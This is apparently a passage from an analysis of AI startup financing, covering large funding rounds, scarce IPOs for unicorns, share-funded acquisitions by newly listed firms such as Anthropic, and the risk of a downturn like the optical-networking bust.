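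Investors have not become more selective in the same way. Besides the rounds at Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes, Gimlet Labs, which works on running AI models efficiently, raised $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* reports that this was 16 times its previous valuation. Judged by funding costs, the AI market is far from mature. But each of these rounds raises the price the startup will eventually need from a buyer.

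Most highly valued startups can't count on an IPO. At the third quarter's pace of 18 IPOs, it would take almost fourteen years for all 992 unicorns to list, even if no new ones joined. WilmerHale's count of failures is older, from 2025, and covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about AI startups in particular.

The giant listings of 2026 may help smaller startups because Anthropic and SpaceX can now buy them with shares that have a public price. A $6 billion purchase would cost Anthropic less than half a percent of its first-day market value, whereas Cisco gave up about 3% of its shares for Cerent. Anthropic can therefore afford many more purchases of this size, as long as its shares hold their value.

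This also makes AI startups depend on the same few share prices. A fall in those prices would reduce what buyers can offer, make IPOs harder, and probably frighten the investors who fund the startups. Optical-networking startups lost their buyers, their access to IPOs, and their investors within about a year. A company like Bun, with four years of cash and a small team, might outlast a fall like that. A lab that spends billions on computing would need new money much sooner, most likely from a large company that could set the terms.
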